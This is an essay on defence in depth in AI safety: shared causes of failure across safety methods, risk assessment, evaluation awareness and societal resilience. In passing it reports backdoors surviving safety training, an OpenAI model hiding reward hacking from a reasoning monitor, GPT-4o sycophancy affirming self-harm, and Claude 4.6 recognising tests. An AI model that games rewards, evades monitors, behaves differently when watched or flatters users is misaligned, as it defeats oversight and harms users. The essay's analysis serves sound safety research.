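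Using several methods does not always work. In one experiment that Dung and Mai describe, researchers gave a model a "backdoor", harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training, and the backdoor survived all of them.

### What a shared cause of failure does

An accident in January 1961 shows how one event can defeat several defences. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft made two others useless, so only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion.

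Suppose each of three defences fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that half of each defence's failures come from a single shared cause, which occurs 5% of the time and disables all three. The other failures remain independent. All three defences then fail together about 5% of the time, about 50 times as often as before, even though each defence is as reliable as it was.

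| Defences in use (illustrative) | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three that fail independently | 0.1% |
| Three with a shared cause of failure | 5.01% |
| Those three, plus a fourth with the same shared cause | 5.00% |
| Those three, plus a fourth that fails half the time for unrelated reasons | 2.51% |

Here, even a defence that fails half the time helps far more than another good defence with the same weakness. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods.

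### Which methods are likely to fail together

Dung and Mai examined seven methods for making AI systems safe through training or design. For each one, they considered whether seven conditions could defeat it:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the method's cost, such as weaker performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals.
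- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and developers train it on the ratings | 5 |
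| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter how a model represents concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
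| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers use the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of these weaknesses. All three fit easily into the way companies already train models, and all three rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A company that used them together would have fewer than three independent defences.

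Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only condition that clearly defeats both is a system's failure to carry good behaviour over to new situations. However, Dung and Mai know of no one who has built debate into a highly capable general system, so this combination remains a proposal.

The results also suggest that the Consensus's areas are a poor guide to which techniques have independent weaknesses. The Consensus places debate under control and training on feedback under development, yet debate and AI feedback share five weaknesses. AI feedback and representation engineering both fit under development but share only two.

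These findings are tentative. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They relied on theoretical argument and existing studies, and did not measure how often any method fails. The analysis is also not entirely consistent. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in their summary table.

The paper also leaves out safety evaluations and monitoring, which make up much of risk assessment and control. It describes them as promising additions to a layered defence because they work so differently from training. The paper is therefore good evidence that methods within development can fail together, but it offers much less evidence on whether the three areas can.

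### Links between the areas

There are also some reasons to expect shared failures across the areas. The 2026 Consensus notes that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, although nobody has verified that the overseeing AI is aligned with its developers' intentions. If a company used closely related models to train, test and monitor a new system, a flaw the models shared could affect all three.

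One defence can also damage another. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. Training the model to pass the monitor's checks can make the monitor less reliable, as when an OpenAI model learned to hide its reward hacking.

Commercial pressure can also weaken all three areas at once. A company in a hurry to release a model might shorten its tests, skip some safety training and put off work on monitoring. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some prominent recent incidents and known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were not enough to make companies act. Better techniques in all three areas would not have helped unless companies used them.

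### Whether risk assessment is a layer

Safety training can keep a model from writing a dangerous answer, and a content filter can stop the answer if the model writes it anyway. A risk assessment helps developers decide when to use these defences, but it cannot stop anything by itself. The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

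An error in assessment can therefore weaken development and control at the same time. If a filter misses a dangerous request, the model may still refuse it because of its training. But if a test fails to detect that a model is dangerous, the developer may skip both the extra training and the extra monitoring. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these safeguards stop 99% of attacks but tests miss one dangerous model in ten. Developers would then release that model without the safeguards, and the 99% success rate would not apply to it.

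Casper and Mindermann give an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes such errors more likely because the model may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output frequently indicated that it recognised the test. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

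Apollo's conclusion means that Claude 4.6's good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It does not mean that the model behaved badly outside tests. The same problem affects verification, which is part of development and also relies on testing, and developers who use tests to check whether their monitors work. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could therefore mislead researchers in all three areas.

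Researchers can try to remove the clues that let a system recognise a test, or look for suspicious behaviour during the test. Monitoring provides another check, but only once people are using the system. Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests.

### Areas of research and layers of defence

The three areas may only organise research, with the techniques within them forming the layers. The Consensus supports this reading, since it applies the defence-in-depth model to groups of research topics. So does the *Second Key Update*, by Bengio and colleagues. It lists four layers (training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience), and risk assessment is not one of them. Casper and Mindermann also helped write that update.

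The reply is convincing, but it means funding all three areas does not guarantee layered protection. A funder could support a test, a training method and a monitor that all fail against a model that hides its intentions. To avoid this, the funder would have to choose a specific danger, list the techniques meant to prevent it, and ask what could make them all fail together.

Ee and colleagues adapt several ways of choosing layers from cybersecurity. An organisation can work through the stages of a system's life, which encourages it to deal with problems early but may miss activities that span several stages. It can instead list the functions it needs to perform, such as governance. This helps against unforeseen threats but makes it hard to tell whether a particular threat is covered. Listing attackers' methods makes it easier to check coverage of deliberate attacks, but leaves out accidents.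 Ee and colleagues recommend combining these approaches. The Consensus is closest to the first, so it would benefit from a separate check against specific threats.

There is still a good case for working in all three areas, because each does a job that the others cannot. Developers need assessment to know which safeguards a system requires, and if they found a danger but had no safeguards, they could do little except withhold the system. This case would hold even if methods from different areas often failed together.

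### Harms that layers do not stop

The International AI Safety Report warns that defence in depth is generally not enough for systemic risks, which can cause harm even when no safeguard fails.

For example, the 2026 Report cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking. A tool could have this effect while passing its safety tests, meeting its specification and giving its monitors nothing to detect. Risk assessment might still identify the problem through long-term studies of users, but making the tool more reliable could encourage people to depend on it more.

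### The fourth area

Singapore organised a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The 2026 Consensus followed in July and made societal resilience a fourth area. Casper and Mindermann explain that growing numbers of incidents involving misuse and malfunctions had shown that society also had to prepare for the failures and misuse that prevention would miss.

The drafters also say that existing methods could have prevented many of the incidents, which suggests that part of the problem was companies' failure to use those methods. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence for this change, since they support stronger incentives at least as much as research on resilience.

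A better argument is that a single decision to publish a model's weights weakens the defences that both development and control provide, because other people can remove safeguards and the developer can no longer monitor every user. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models. Some measures outside the model still work. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used.

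The 2026 edition moved much of the material in its new area, societal resilience, from control. This material included user monitoring, incident response and other work on the wider AI ecosystem, such as watermarks and methods for tracing models. The edition also gave infrastructure and institutions for AI agents their own section. Control now takes up four pages and societal resilience six.

Some of the transferred work doesn't fit well under its new heading. For example, a company that identifies a malicious customer and closes the account is preventing harm rather than helping society withstand it. The fourth area gives resilience more prominence, but not all of the work in it is a new layer of defence.

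### Resilience in the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report, published in February, also treats resilience as part of layered defence, as an additional layer at the level of society. It describes defence in depth as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures. Its example of technical safeguards is a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a further content monitor.

They divide resilience into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, an organisation could require more than a password to log in, isolate infected parts of its network, restore its data from offline backups, and report the incident so others can learn from it.

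The 2026 Report is not quite consistent about systemic risks. In its section on risk management, it says that defence in depth may play less of a role in managing them. But it also describes resilience as a form of defence in depth, and in its section on resilience it suggests unemployment insurance and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. These measures could reduce the harm from a systemic change even though they would not prevent it.

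The 2026 Report probably shaped the content of the resilience area in the 2026 Consensus. The 2026 Consensus links the area to the 2026 Report's resilience section, and cites the International AI Safety Report for a list of aims that includes resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting. The *Second Key Update* had also listed resilience as a layer in November 2025, eight months before the 2026 Consensus made it an area. However, the 2026 Consensus gives the growth in incidents as the reason for creating the area.

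The 2025 Consensus also influenced the 2026 Report, which cites it on ecosystem monitoring and technical safeguards and mentions its three research areas. These citations do not show that the 2025 Consensus inspired the section on resilience. The question is harder to settle because some people worked on both publications, so ideas could have passed between them without a citation. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, contributed to the 2026 Consensus, and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both.

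### How much protection resilience adds

Resilience measures are likely to be more independent of the other defences than an extra filter would be, because many of them do not rely on the AI system. For example, an offline backup works the same whether an attacker got past a model's safeguards or used a model that had none.

But resilience measures can depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with good backups could face a similar problem if the cyberattack that hit it also cut off its electricity or its suppliers.

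The 2026 Report finds little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI. Many of its examples come from older problems, such as disease outbreaks and ordinary cyberattacks. Some defensive tools may also help attackers. For example, people can use a program that finds software weaknesses either to repair them or to exploit them.
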